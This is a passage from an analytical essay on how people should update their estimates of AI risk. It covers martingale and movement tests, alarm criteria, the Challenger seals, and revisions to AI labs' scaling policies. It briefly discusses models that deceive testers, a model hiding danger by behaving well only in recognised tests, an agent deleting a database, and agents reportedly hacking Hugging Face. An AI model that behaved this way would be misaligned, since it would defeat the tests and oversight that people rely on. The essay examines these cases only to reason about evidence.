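Deadlines aren't the only cause. In January 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. Lewis argues that someone with this view should expect the next piece of news to probably favour Macron, since they think he will probably win. Good news might raise their estimate to 63%, and bad news, being more surprising, might lower it to 54%. If good news has a two-in-three chance, the average is still 60%.

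Lewis was replying in part to Yudkowsky, who had mocked people for updating slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Taken literally, that criticism would also apply to the engineer. It is fair only when someone could have predicted the average change and not just its direction.

A long run of small falls in concern is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it doesn't vindicate people who were calm from the start either. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a flaw at zero. Nine times in ten, the engineer will move towards the sceptic's view after one quarter, even if her 20% was exactly right. Lewis makes the point with ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves towards the forecaster. But the forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error on which lower is better, is 0.196 against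 the crowd's 0.180, because the one miss raises the forecaster's score by more than the nine hits lower it.

The theorem does rule out expecting small falls with no possible large rise to balance them, and it limits the chance anyone can give to a large rise. Someone with a 1% credence in catastrophe can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If they gave it a 20% chance, those futures alone would contribute two percentage points to an average that has to be 1%. So a person who says 1%, but thinks next year's models will quite probably move them to 10%, should raise their estimate now. The same limit applies to someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe and thinks they might become much more hopeful later.

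The limit is much looser for falls. Someone at 20% can think there is up to about an 82% chance of falling to 2%. So people can easily be confident, and honestly so, that their concern about a risk will decline, as long as they take the remaining possibilities seriously.

Sometimes a person should expect their concern to rise even though they think the danger probably isn't real. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a far more capable model will come out next year, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, and almost no chance of catastrophe otherwise. She then puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 7%. Her estimate will probably rise to 10% when the model appears, and that wouldn't be panic. If it rises to 40%, she needs to explain what surprised her, since she already expected the model. She may have found it worse than she imagined. Or she may not have taken her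 own forecast seriously until the model came out, in which case her earlier estimate was too low.

A record with no small changes doesn't prove a fault either. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational agent could change its estimate by a percentage point in most weeks. People tend to change their estimates in larger steps, partly because they only occasionally work out a new number. One sudden drop can then reflect several months of evidence they hadn't yet counted.

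### When "we caught it" is a good reason

The colleague's defence of the safeguards is stronger than the two-outcome example suggests, because an incident that the company catches in testing is different from one that users discover after release. There are then three possible results: no incident, an incident caught in testing, and an incident discovered by users. The first two may both be reassuring if the third is alarming enough.

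Suppose the claim is that the company's safeguards are too weak to stop a dangerous model, and the colleague gives it 20%. He might reason like this:

| Result this quarter | Probability if safeguards are weak | Probability if they are sound | Overall probability | Credence in weak safeguards afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem caught in testing | 10% | 25% | 22% | 9% |
| Problem found in use | 40% | 3% | 10% | 77% |
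| Nothing found | 50% | 72% | 68% | 15% |

These figures average to 20%, apart from rounding. On these assumptions, a problem caught in testing is more reassuring than no problem at all, since sound safeguards catch problems more often. "We caught it, so the safeguards work" can be a sensible inference only for someone who would raise their estimate to about 77% if users found the problem first.

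The categories have to stay fixed. If a user reports a dangerous failure and the company withdraws the model within a day, somebody will want to count that failure as "caught". If the category includes such cases, the alarming result can hardly occur, and a caught failure no longer justifies a fall to 9%. The inference also applies only to the safeguards. A test that catches a model trying to deceive its operators can make people more confident in the test and more worried about the model.

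After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, some people took comfort because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe, according to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*. How people read the accident depended on what they already thought of nuclear power. The article gives this as one reason the longer-term reaction was fairly mild. More people still favoured building plants than opposed it, though by a narrower margin.

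Each reading is coherent on its own. To test a supporter of nuclear power, we would need to know whether they would have changed their mind if the emergency systems had failed, or blamed an old design and kept their view. An opponent should be able to say what a reassuring accident would have looked like. If they say that any accident proves the danger, then years without accidents have to count in favour of nuclear power.

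### Evidence that someone else selected

Observers outside AI companies mostly don't see test results. They see the results that somebody chose to publish. Demski argues that in such cases the two possibilities to compare are seeing a report and not seeing one:

P(H) = P(H | report) × P(report) + P(H | no report) × P(no report)

Suppose a company tests every model before release and publishes only the passes. A flawed model passes with probability 0.4 and a sound one with probability 0.9. An observer who thinks a model has a 20% chance of being flawed should lower that to 10% if the company announces a pass and raise it to 60% if it doesn't. Many people make only the first update, because missing announcements don't show up in the news. Someone who updates only on the announcements will grow steadily calmer, whether or not the models are getting safer.

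If the company can repeat the test until the model passes, an announced pass is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. If a flawed model now gets a published pass with probability 0.95 and a sound one with probability 0.99, the announcement should lower her credence that the model is flawed only from 20% to about 19%.

Evidence selected to support a conclusion can still be informative. Demski used to ignore arguments from people who had picked their evidence this way, but came to think this was a mistake. A mathematical proof is still a proof even if its author never looked for a disproof. He advises working out how convincing a case you would expect to see given the selection, then updating on how the actual case differs. If a company has every reason to present its model well but offers only a vague paragraph about safety, readers have some cause for concern.

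People who follow bad news about AI can become too worried, because journalists report the day an agent deletes a company's database and not the many days when agents do as they are told. A reader who becomes more worried with each story should become less worried in a month with fewer stories than they expected, but few readers count the stories.

### From incoherence to motive

If someone's two answers both lie below their starting credence, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but we can't tell why from the numbers alone. The colleague may want his employer's product to be safe. He may have grown so used to incidents that one more hardly affects him. Or he may be bad at imagining how he would react to something that hasn't happened.

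A single small violation proves little, because people round their numbers. Someone who goes from 20% to 18% after an incident may have meant "about the same". That is still a strange response from anyone who thinks incidents are six times as likely when there is a flaw, and the same shortfall across ten different kinds of incident would be hard to explain by rounding.

An observer can look for a motive by changing what the person stands to gain, for example by describing the incident to the colleague again but saying it happened to a rival company's model. If he now says 50%, and he can't point to a relevant difference between the two companies, his loyalties are a likely explanation. If he barely reacts to the rival's incident either, habituation or a general confidence in AI becomes more plausible. Timing also helps, because a motive can affect his judgement from the first incident, whereas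 habituation builds up through repetition.

His failure to explain himself isn't conclusive. Demski warns against assuming that people are wrong whenever they can't give a reason, since experts often have good grounds they can't put into words. Such grounds might justify a low credence after an incident, but they can't justify lowering it after every possible result, because he already had them when he said 20%.

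People also shouldn't fail the test for correcting a mistake. Someone who said 1% last year without much thought, and says 10% now, may have realized that the first figure was silly. Staying near 1% just to look consistent would be foolish. The test compares answers a person gives at the same time about different possible results, so admitting that an earlier estimate was wrong doesn't count as a violation.

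### Good behaviour as a sign of concealment

Critics often say that claims about AI risk are unfalsifiable because worried people treat a model's misbehaviour as proof that it is dangerous and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Anyone who reasons this way makes Warren's mistake and fails the test just as the colleague does. If good behaviour makes you more confident that a model is dangerous, bad behaviour has to make you less confident, and hardly anyone would accept that.

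A more careful worrier can reasonably reply that a dangerous system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well in a test with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.99. If the worrier starts with a 20% credence that the model is dangerous, misbehaviour raises it to about 71%, while good behaviour lowers it only to about 18.5%. The worrier can therefore coherently remain almost as concerned as before. Yudkowsky makes the same allowance for gaps in the fossil record, since fossils form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never existed.

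The test depends on distinguishing "this hardly reassures me" from "this worries me more", which people confuse in conversation. As with Warren's saboteurs, good behaviour can make skilful concealment more probable by ruling out clumsy misbehaviour, but it should still lower the overall probability of danger.

The one exception is that good behaviour could be alarming if it were too good. If safe models usually make a few harmless mistakes in a long test, and a model that recognised the test would make none, a flawless performance might be evidence of concealment. Anyone who believes this must find a few harmless mistakes reassuring, and should say so before the test.

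Someone who replies that behaviour in tests can't reassure them much, because the model may be concealing something, should name what could. It might be good behaviour in settings the model can't recognise as tests, or a method of inspecting its internal workings that has already exposed deliberately planted flaws. If no possible observation could lower their credence, then by the same theorem none can raise it, and they have no grounds for citing the latest incident as support. And if they accept experiments as evidence when the results are bad, they can't demand a theoretical proof of safety when the results are good.

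The charge of unfalsifiability is right about some worried people and wrong about others. Strict falsification is too demanding a standard for either side, since one quiet year can't refute a 5% annual risk and one incident can't refute a low one. It is enough that some results would lower a person's credence and others would raise it, by amounts that balance when weighted by how likely each result is. Sceptics also fail this test if they take every harmless incident to show that the fears were exaggerated and every harmful one to show only that some company was careless, because then no incident can raise their concern.

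### Writing both answers down first

Once people know a result, they can easily believe they would have responded sensibly to the opposite one, so it helps to write down both responses before the result arrives. Yudkowsky gives much the same reason for scientists recording their predictions in advance.

The engineer could do this on one sheet of paper at the start of each quarter. She writes down the claim, her current credence and a list of possible results that covers every outcome without overlap. The list should include "The company published nothing" if that could happen. Next to each result she writes its probability and the credence she would have if it occurred. Then she multiplies each probability by the credence beside it and adds up the products.

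Suppose she starts at 20% on weak safeguards and uses the overall probabilities from the table of three results. In her first draft, she would move to 15% if testing catches a problem, 25% if users find one and 15% if nobody finds anything. These average to 16%, which doesn't match her starting 20%, so she should decide which number to change before she learns the result. Perhaps she is less worried than she thought, and 16% is her real credence. If she stands by 20% and the other two answers, a problem found in use has to raise her to 65%, not 25%. People who do this for the first time may find that they had never seriously considered the bad result.

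She should give a dated copy to someone else. When the quarter ends, she compares her new credence with the one she wrote down. She may have good reasons to depart from it, since an incident always comes with details nobody listed, but she should write those reasons next to the original figure.

The test is harder to run after the event, because a person who hears both questions together can easily make the answers match. With a large enough group of staff, an observer can avoid this problem by splitting the group at random before the next result is due. Half read that the quarter ended with a serious incident, half read that it was quiet, and everyone says how worried they would be. If both halves report clearly less worry than the whole group did beforehand, the staff expect to be reassured whatever happens.

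## Can a record of someone's past estimates reveal habituation?

Writing down both answers in advance only works for results that haven't arrived yet. But many people who follow AI have already given dated estimates in forecasts, surveys and interviews, and an observer can check these without asking them anything. The rule that expected future credence equals present credence holds on every one of those dates:

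average of the next credence, given everything so far = current credence

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A calibrated person's credences can rise or fall, but their history should not let anyone predict which way the next change will go on average. If an observer can predict from the engineer's last five estimates that her next one will be two points lower on average, the engineer failed to use information she had.

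### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this property into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Their first measure, movement, is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Their second, uncertainty, is p(1 − p) for a credence p, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … up to the last estimate

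uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

For a calibrated person, the expected movement in her estimates equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. If she keeps changing her estimate, she should, on average, be becoming more certain.

In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and says how likely it is that both will land heads:

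| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero. No single row has a movement of 3/16, but movement and the reduction in uncertainty only have to match on average.

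The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is the credence now and p′ is the next one, then over that step

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

For a calibrated person, the average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The test detects a tendency to slip back towards 50%, which makes the difference positive, and a tendency to move away from 50%, which makes it negative.

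### A steady fall from 40% to 5%

Suppose someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe falls from 40% to 5% in seven steps of five percentage points each.

movement = 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175

uncertainty reduction = 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1925

A calibrated person could easily produce a record that falls from 40% to 5% in five-point steps, even though its uncertainty reduction (the fall in p(1 − p), here 0.1925) is eleven times its movement (the sum of squared changes, here 0.0175). Suppose each step carries a small chance of decisive bad news, which would raise the person's credence to 100%, and that otherwise it drops by five points. For the credences to form a martingale, meaning that the expected next credence always equals the current one, the chance of bad news has to be about 8% at the first step and about 5% at the last. The person then has a 63% chance of reaching 5% without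 a jump. In the other 37% of cases, the credence jumps to 100% and movement averages about 0.54. Averaged over all cases, movement and uncertainty reduction are both about 0.21.

That 63% is also the highest chance that someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% can give to their estimate ever falling to 5%, by any route. This follows from the earlier limit on large rises. In an essay on how worry about AI should change over time, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that a credence has at most a 1/x chance of rising x-fold. When the credence in a catastrophe falls from 40% to 5%, the credence that there won't be one rises from 60% to 95%, and 60/95 is 63%.

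One steady decline therefore doesn't prove habituation, but many together would be suspicious. Suppose someone gave 40% to each of ten unrelated hazards, and every estimate later fell to 5%. For a calibrated person, each decline has at most a 63% chance of happening, so the chance of all ten is at most about 1%. The observer has to count every question that started at 40%, since anyone who picks out the declines afterwards can find ten in a large enough collection.

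The questions should also allow a jump to appear in the record. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to raise their estimate to 100%, so the surviving records would lack that jump even if everyone were calibrated. Questions about smaller harms, such as whether an AI agent will shut down a hospital network by a given date, don't have this problem.

Too much movement is easier to detect than too little, and sometimes a single record is enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a calibrated person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Someone who starts at 50%, moves to 80%, and then swings six times between 80% and 20% as the headlines change would have a total of 2.25 and fail the test, even if nobody knew what evidence they had seen.

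### How real forecasters move

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who together gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The study's organisers encouraged the volunteers to update their forecasts. Overall, the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to account for this.

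The tendency seems to be a personal trait. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. An observer could therefore use someone's record on other subjects as a baseline. If the engineer's forecasts about elections jump around as much as most people's, but her forecasts about AI fall smoothly, habituation becomes a more plausible explanation than a generally calm temperament.

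But failing the test by a little isn't a sign of a psychological problem. One baseball website's algorithm predicts the winner after every play by looking up similar situations in past games, and its predictions had about 7% too little movement. In a large sports-betting market, movement was only about 5% too high, and the excess shrank to about 1% once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small bets.

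### Testing for drift towards calm

The movement test is poor at detecting drift towards low concern because it tests for a pull towards 50% or away from it. If someone slides from 75% to 40% in seven equal steps, their movement is the same as before, 0.0175, but their uncertainty rises by 0.0525, so the test would show too much movement. The same 35-point fall starting at 40% would show too little. In a group with both kinds of people, the two errors could cancel out.

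Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a different test would be better at detecting drift towards one particular belief. That test requires the observer to know which belief the person is likely to favour. With AI risk, the observer can make a reasonable guess. An employee of an AI company may find it comfortable to believe that the risk is low, or a campaigner who has staked a career on the danger that it is high. The observer should choose which direction of drift to test for before looking at the record.

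The simplest drift test averages all the changes, keeping their signs. For a calibrated person, the average should be close to zero, because many small falls balance a few large rises. Suppose the engineer gives 40% to each of thirty independent hazards at the start of a year. By the end, four have happened, and she has lowered the other twenty-six to 5%.

average change = (4 × 60 − 26 × 35) / 30 ≈ −22 points

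If she were calibrated, about eleven of her thirty estimates should have risen to 100%. The chance of four or fewer doing so is about 0.4%, so her record lacks the balance expected of calibrated estimates.

This doesn't yet show habituation, because she may have started out too worried and then learned. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, some forecasters reasoned perfectly but began at 60% when the right starting point was 50%. With a hundred records, the simple drift test rejected calibrated updating 52% of the time, while the movement test did so only 6% of the time. Later events would help show whether the engineer learned or habituated. If she was right to go down to 5%, one or two of the remaining twenty-six hazards should eventually happen, compared with about eight if 40% was right all along.

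A more detailed version of the test checks whether the size of each change depends on where the person started:

change = a + b × current credence

For a calibrated person, a and b should both be zero on average. Suppose instead that the engineer drifts 15% of the way towards a comfortable 4% every quarter. Her estimate will fall by 5.4 points from 40%, but only 0.9 points from 10%. In the equation, b is −0.15 and a is 0.6 points, so the predicted change is zero at 4%. An observer can use that zero point to identify the estimate she is drifting towards. For a forecaster who keeps forgetting old evidence, it would be near 50%.

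Careless reporting can produce the same pattern. If the engineer believes 40% but says 45% one day, her next answer will probably look like a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) runs this regression on an AI agent's beliefs and deals with the problem by using the previous estimate in place of the current one, since the two don't share the same error.

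Upward drift is just as much of a failure. Carlsmith once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by then at 65%. This made him about 92% confident that things would be fine if such systems arrived. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced one, so the 5% was too low. He also describes feeling more worried at a gut level about progress he had already explicitly predicted. A long series of such rises, without falls large enough to balance them, should make an observer as suspicious as a downward drift would.

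### Many small incidents and one large one

People can also become too calm because they misjudge how much each piece of news should change their estimates. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2022) gave 500 people a series of simple problems, each with two equally likely possibilities and one clue of varying strength. People moved too far from 50% when the clue justified an estimate below 60%, and not far enough when it justified 67% or more. The switch from overreacting to underreacting came at about 64%. People treated very weak clues as if they were twice as strong as they were.

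The researchers fitted a curve to these answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer starts at 50% on a dangerous flaw in an AI system, and then sees forty small incidents end harmlessly. Each of these is very weak evidence of safety and should multiply the odds of the flaw by 0.98. Then there is one large incident, which is twenty times as likely if the flaw exists. Applying the curve to each event in turn gives:

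| | Correct credence | Credence predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After forty harmless incidents | 31% | 14% |
| After the large incident | 90% | 55% |

A person who overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence will become too calm if small incidents are weak evidence of safety, and then won't be alarmed enough by a large one. This would look a lot like habituation from outside, but repetition doesn't cause it, because the person overreacts to the fortieth small incident as much as to the first. An observer could tell the two apart by comparing the person's responses to equally informative incidents early and late in the record. If the small incidents had been weak evidence of danger, the same bias would have made the person too worried.

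The experiment did not test as many as forty steps. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people underreact to the number of clues they receive, so someone who reads about all forty incidents in one annual report may change their mind too little. Participants with more practice at the task made smaller errors.

The same pattern appeared in markets with real money at stake. The beliefs implied by more than four million daily prices of options on the US stock market moved too much when the outcome was months away, and about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. Betting on four of five major sports also followed the pattern, and hockey was a partial exception. If AI catastrophe is decades away and most news about it is weak, we should expect people's estimates to fluctuate too much, and we should be surprised to find a large group whose estimates moved smoothly down.

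### Ignored evidence, shared evidence and noise

A person who has stopped taking in news passes the movement test. If the engineer says 10% before the first incident and 10% after the fiftieth, her movement and her uncertainty reduction are both zero. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of evidence has the same record as a calibrated person who never received it. The test can therefore only detect habituation that makes people's estimates drift. To detect habituation that leaves an estimate unchanged while the evidence gets worse, the observer needs to know what evidence was available.

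Colleagues' records are also less informative than they look. Ten people in one office who read the same reports might all go from 40% to 5% on the same question. If their records were independent, the chance of this would be at most 1%, but if they all respond to the reports in the same way, they are effectively one record and the chance is up to 63%. Augenblick and Rabin's analysis of forecasters allowed for correlations between different people's forecasts of the same event and between one person's forecasts of different events. An observer of AI companies would need to do the same, and might find that a hundred employees provide only a handful of independent cases.

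Random reporting errors inflate movement because each one shifts the reported credence away from the true figure and then back. If the typical error is three points, each step gains an extra 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. Over the seven steps from 40% to 5%, this adds 0.0126 to a true movement of 0.0175. An observer could therefore miss a smooth drift hidden by careless reporting, or blame someone for excess movement caused by a badly worded survey. Trading also adds noise to options prices. In *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2022) estimated the size of this noise and removed it before testing the market's beliefs.

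Gaps in a record are less of a problem. If someone gives an estimate only once a year, the expected movement between estimates still equals the expected uncertainty reduction. But an observer needs many records when the changes are small. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the usual statistical test only when total movement across all records is at least 3, which would take more than 170 declines like the one from 40% to 5%.

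### Why shifting dates prove little

On Metaculus, forecasters also predict when advanced AI will arrive, and people often treat changes in the median date as a sign of overreaction. The test can't support that accusation on its own. A probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, so we know when a change is large. An expected date has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be very likely for a calibrated person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. The rule for expected values uses the variance, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread:

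expected movement in the expected value = expected reduction in variance

Suppose a forecaster expects advanced AI in 2045, with a standard deviation of 20 years. Her variance is 20² = 400. If news brings her expected date forward to 2040, the movement is 5² = 25, a small part of her variance. If her standard deviation were three years, her variance would be only 9, and the same shift would be much more surprising.

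Medians are even harder to interpret, because they don't have to form a martingale. Someone who gives a 49% chance to 2030 and a 51% chance to 2060 has a median of 2060. If she moves two percentage points to the earlier date, her median jumps thirty years to 2030, even though her view has hardly changed.

Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, faced the same difficulty when they studied what Americans expected to be paid. They could run the test only because the survey also asked how likely people thought different pay ranges were. They found more than five times as much movement in beliefs as reduction in uncertainty, and their simulations suggested that reporting errors alone were unlikely to explain the excess movement. They also note that a wrong starting belief can break the martingale property even in someone who updates correctly.

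When the forecast is a date for AI's arrival, the simplest solution is to use the probability that forecasters give to arrival by a fixed year, such as 2035. The movement test applies to this probability because it is an ordinary credence. But one crowd's changing answer to one question is still a single record, and the crowd may include different people each year.

### Tests on forecasts of AI risk

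Nobody appears to have published a test like this on people's forecasts of AI risk, but researchers have used the method on AI systems. *Martingale Score* (2025), for example, checks whether language models become entrenched in their first opinions when they reason about forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket.

The closest thing for people worried about AI may be a rough calculation in the comments on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. One commenter noticed that their probability of doom often moved by five points within one to three weeks. A calibrated person who starts at 50% and always moves by five points should expect to take about a hundred steps before reaching certainty. Over ten years, that is slightly less than one step a month, so the commenter concluded that they were updating "too much". They guessed that most of the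 changes came from thinking further about the problem rather than from new facts.

If someone changed their estimate once a fortnight for ten years, the total movement would be 0.65, compared with an expected 0.25. That is a large excess, but rejecting calibrated updating from one person's record would require a movement of 2.07.

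## Were the alarm criteria set in advance, and were they kept?

AI companies seldom publish their probabilities of disaster, so an observer can't run these tests on them. But some have published alarm criteria, which are advance statements of what observations would warrant more concern or a specified action. An observer can compare those promises with what the companies later did.

A criterion written in advance helps distinguish habituation from learning. People who are getting used to a danger tend to move their standard towards whatever they last saw, while people who have learned something can keep the old standard on record and explain what was wrong with it.

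Suppose the engineer's company won't release a model that deceives its testers in more than 5% of test runs. The first model scores 4% and passes. The second scores 6%, and the team decides that 5% was a bit arbitrary and raises the limit to 7%. The next two models score 8% and 11%, and the team raises the limit to 9% and then 12%. All four models pass, although three exceed the original limit and the rate of deception has nearly tripled.

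If the team raises the limit whenever a model's score exceeds it, safe and dangerous models all pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't reassure anyone.

### What makes a criterion testable

Nobody could show that the company had broken the criterion "If our models become seriously deceptive, we will respond appropriately." The engineer could instead write, "If the model deceives testers in more than 5% of runs on the March test set, the head of safety will halt its release and will announce the result by 1 June." This version specifies a measurable event, a date, a response and a person with the authority to declare that the event has happened.

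If any of these is missing, the company can avoid the alarm. Without a date, the team can keep testing until people lose interest. If the rule names no response, a breach may lead only to a meeting. And if the person who declares a breach must also meet the launch deadline, the rule depends on that person's willingness to miss it.

People who are worried about AI risk need criteria too. A campaigner might write in 2024 that she'd be less worried if powerful models were publicly available for two years without helping anyone carry out a mass killing. If that happens and she then asks for five years, she has moved her standard just as the engineer's team did.

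### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside. Engineers had designed the joint assuming that gas wouldn't damage the rings at all.

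On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded 0.053 inches of one of the O-rings that sealed its booster joints. By the original standard, the joint wasn't working, but the shuttle kept flying. According to the Rogers Commission's report (1986), after more erosion in early 1984, engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so they concluded that erosion was no reason to delay a launch. In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA managers then placed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The commission found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

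The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised this reasoning in his appendix to the report. Officials had noted that erosion on an earlier flight went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Since nobody fully understood the cause, the next flight might produce much deeper damage. He also found that NASA's criteria for certifying flights often developed a "gradually decreasing strictness". In Embrace The Red, Rehberger makes much the same complaint about AI companies.

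On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA manager objected that the eve of a launch was a terrible time to invent new launch criteria, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The NASA manager had a point about the timing, because a limit that people first hear about when it would stop them looks like an excuse. If the engineers had written this limit into the rules a year earlier, NASA would have needed a waiver to launch.

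Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures. They documented the damage, ran tests and gave a technical reason each time they accepted it, and each decision looked reasonable to people who had accepted the one before. So a record of the old standard and a written reason for changing it don't prove that an organisation is learning. It also matters when people found the reason and which decision it supported. At NASA, the reasons that prevailed came after the damage they excused, and they nearly always supported flying.

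### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise specified what would trigger a pause, and pausing would be costly, but the company itself would judge whether its protections were adequate.

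Anthropic made one early change suspiciously soon before it reached a threshold. Since 2024, the policy's third level of security had required Anthropic to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, including by its own employees. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from that requirement. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying the third level's protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Under the old text, it would have had to show that it could stop such an insider, or delay the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the timing. The narrower rule may have been more realistic, because an employee with legitimate access to the weights is one of the hardest thieves to stop, but this was equally true in 2024, when the policy included the broader requirement.

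Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened the policy much more. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, external reviews of them and a roadmap of safety goals, and has an appendix about competitors.

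The argument about competitors is that a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful company takes the lead. Someone who is very frightened of AI could accept this, because it doesn't depend on AI having become safer. A model with inadequate protections is just as dangerous when a rival is close behind. Of the three measures of concern, Anthropic reduced the resources it had committed, but its staff's credence in catastrophe may not have changed. So this revision is poor evidence that the company has got used to the danger.

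Anthropic's removal of its 2023 promise to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards suggests that the original commitment was weaker than it looked. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the promise conditional on their behaviour from the start. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy clearly read as unconditional, which made the change massive. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it was reasonable to hope that rivals would make similar pledges or that governments would require them. Even so, it removed the promise when its models were closer to the levels at which keeping it might be difficult. As far as is publicly known, no model had reached the point of requiring a pause by then, though the old policy would have required one if a later model had.

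The later revisions have been smaller, and at least one tightened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. That partly fixes the problem of a company judging itself. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

In April, Anthropic also announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals are easier to check than "adequate protections", but a company can meet them by doing the work it planned, whereas the pledge to pause would have applied because of what a model could do, regardless of the company's plans.

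### What OpenAI promised to do about critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk from models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. A model would be rated critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or if it could invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI would develop such a model further only if safeguards lowered its risk to high or below, and would release it only if they lowered the risk to medium or below.

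The document included a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are ready, and an outside auditor confirms that they work before the model crosses the threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this version with a new *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The alarm became easier to trigger, because a model now counted as Critical if it could exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It could release the model once its leadership judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no models at this level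 and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

The timing of this revision counts in its favour, because OpenAI made it about sixteen months before it suspected that any model had reached Critical and so had no finished product that would benefit from a favourable definition. But the promised halt was weaker than it sounds, because the company could end it by writing down a standard. A review from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no required level of assurance, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

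### What OpenAI did when GPT-6 Astra reached the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. The scenario imagined in 2023 had given staff six months to prepare.

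OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused, while some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under the new controls. OpenAI had separately paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

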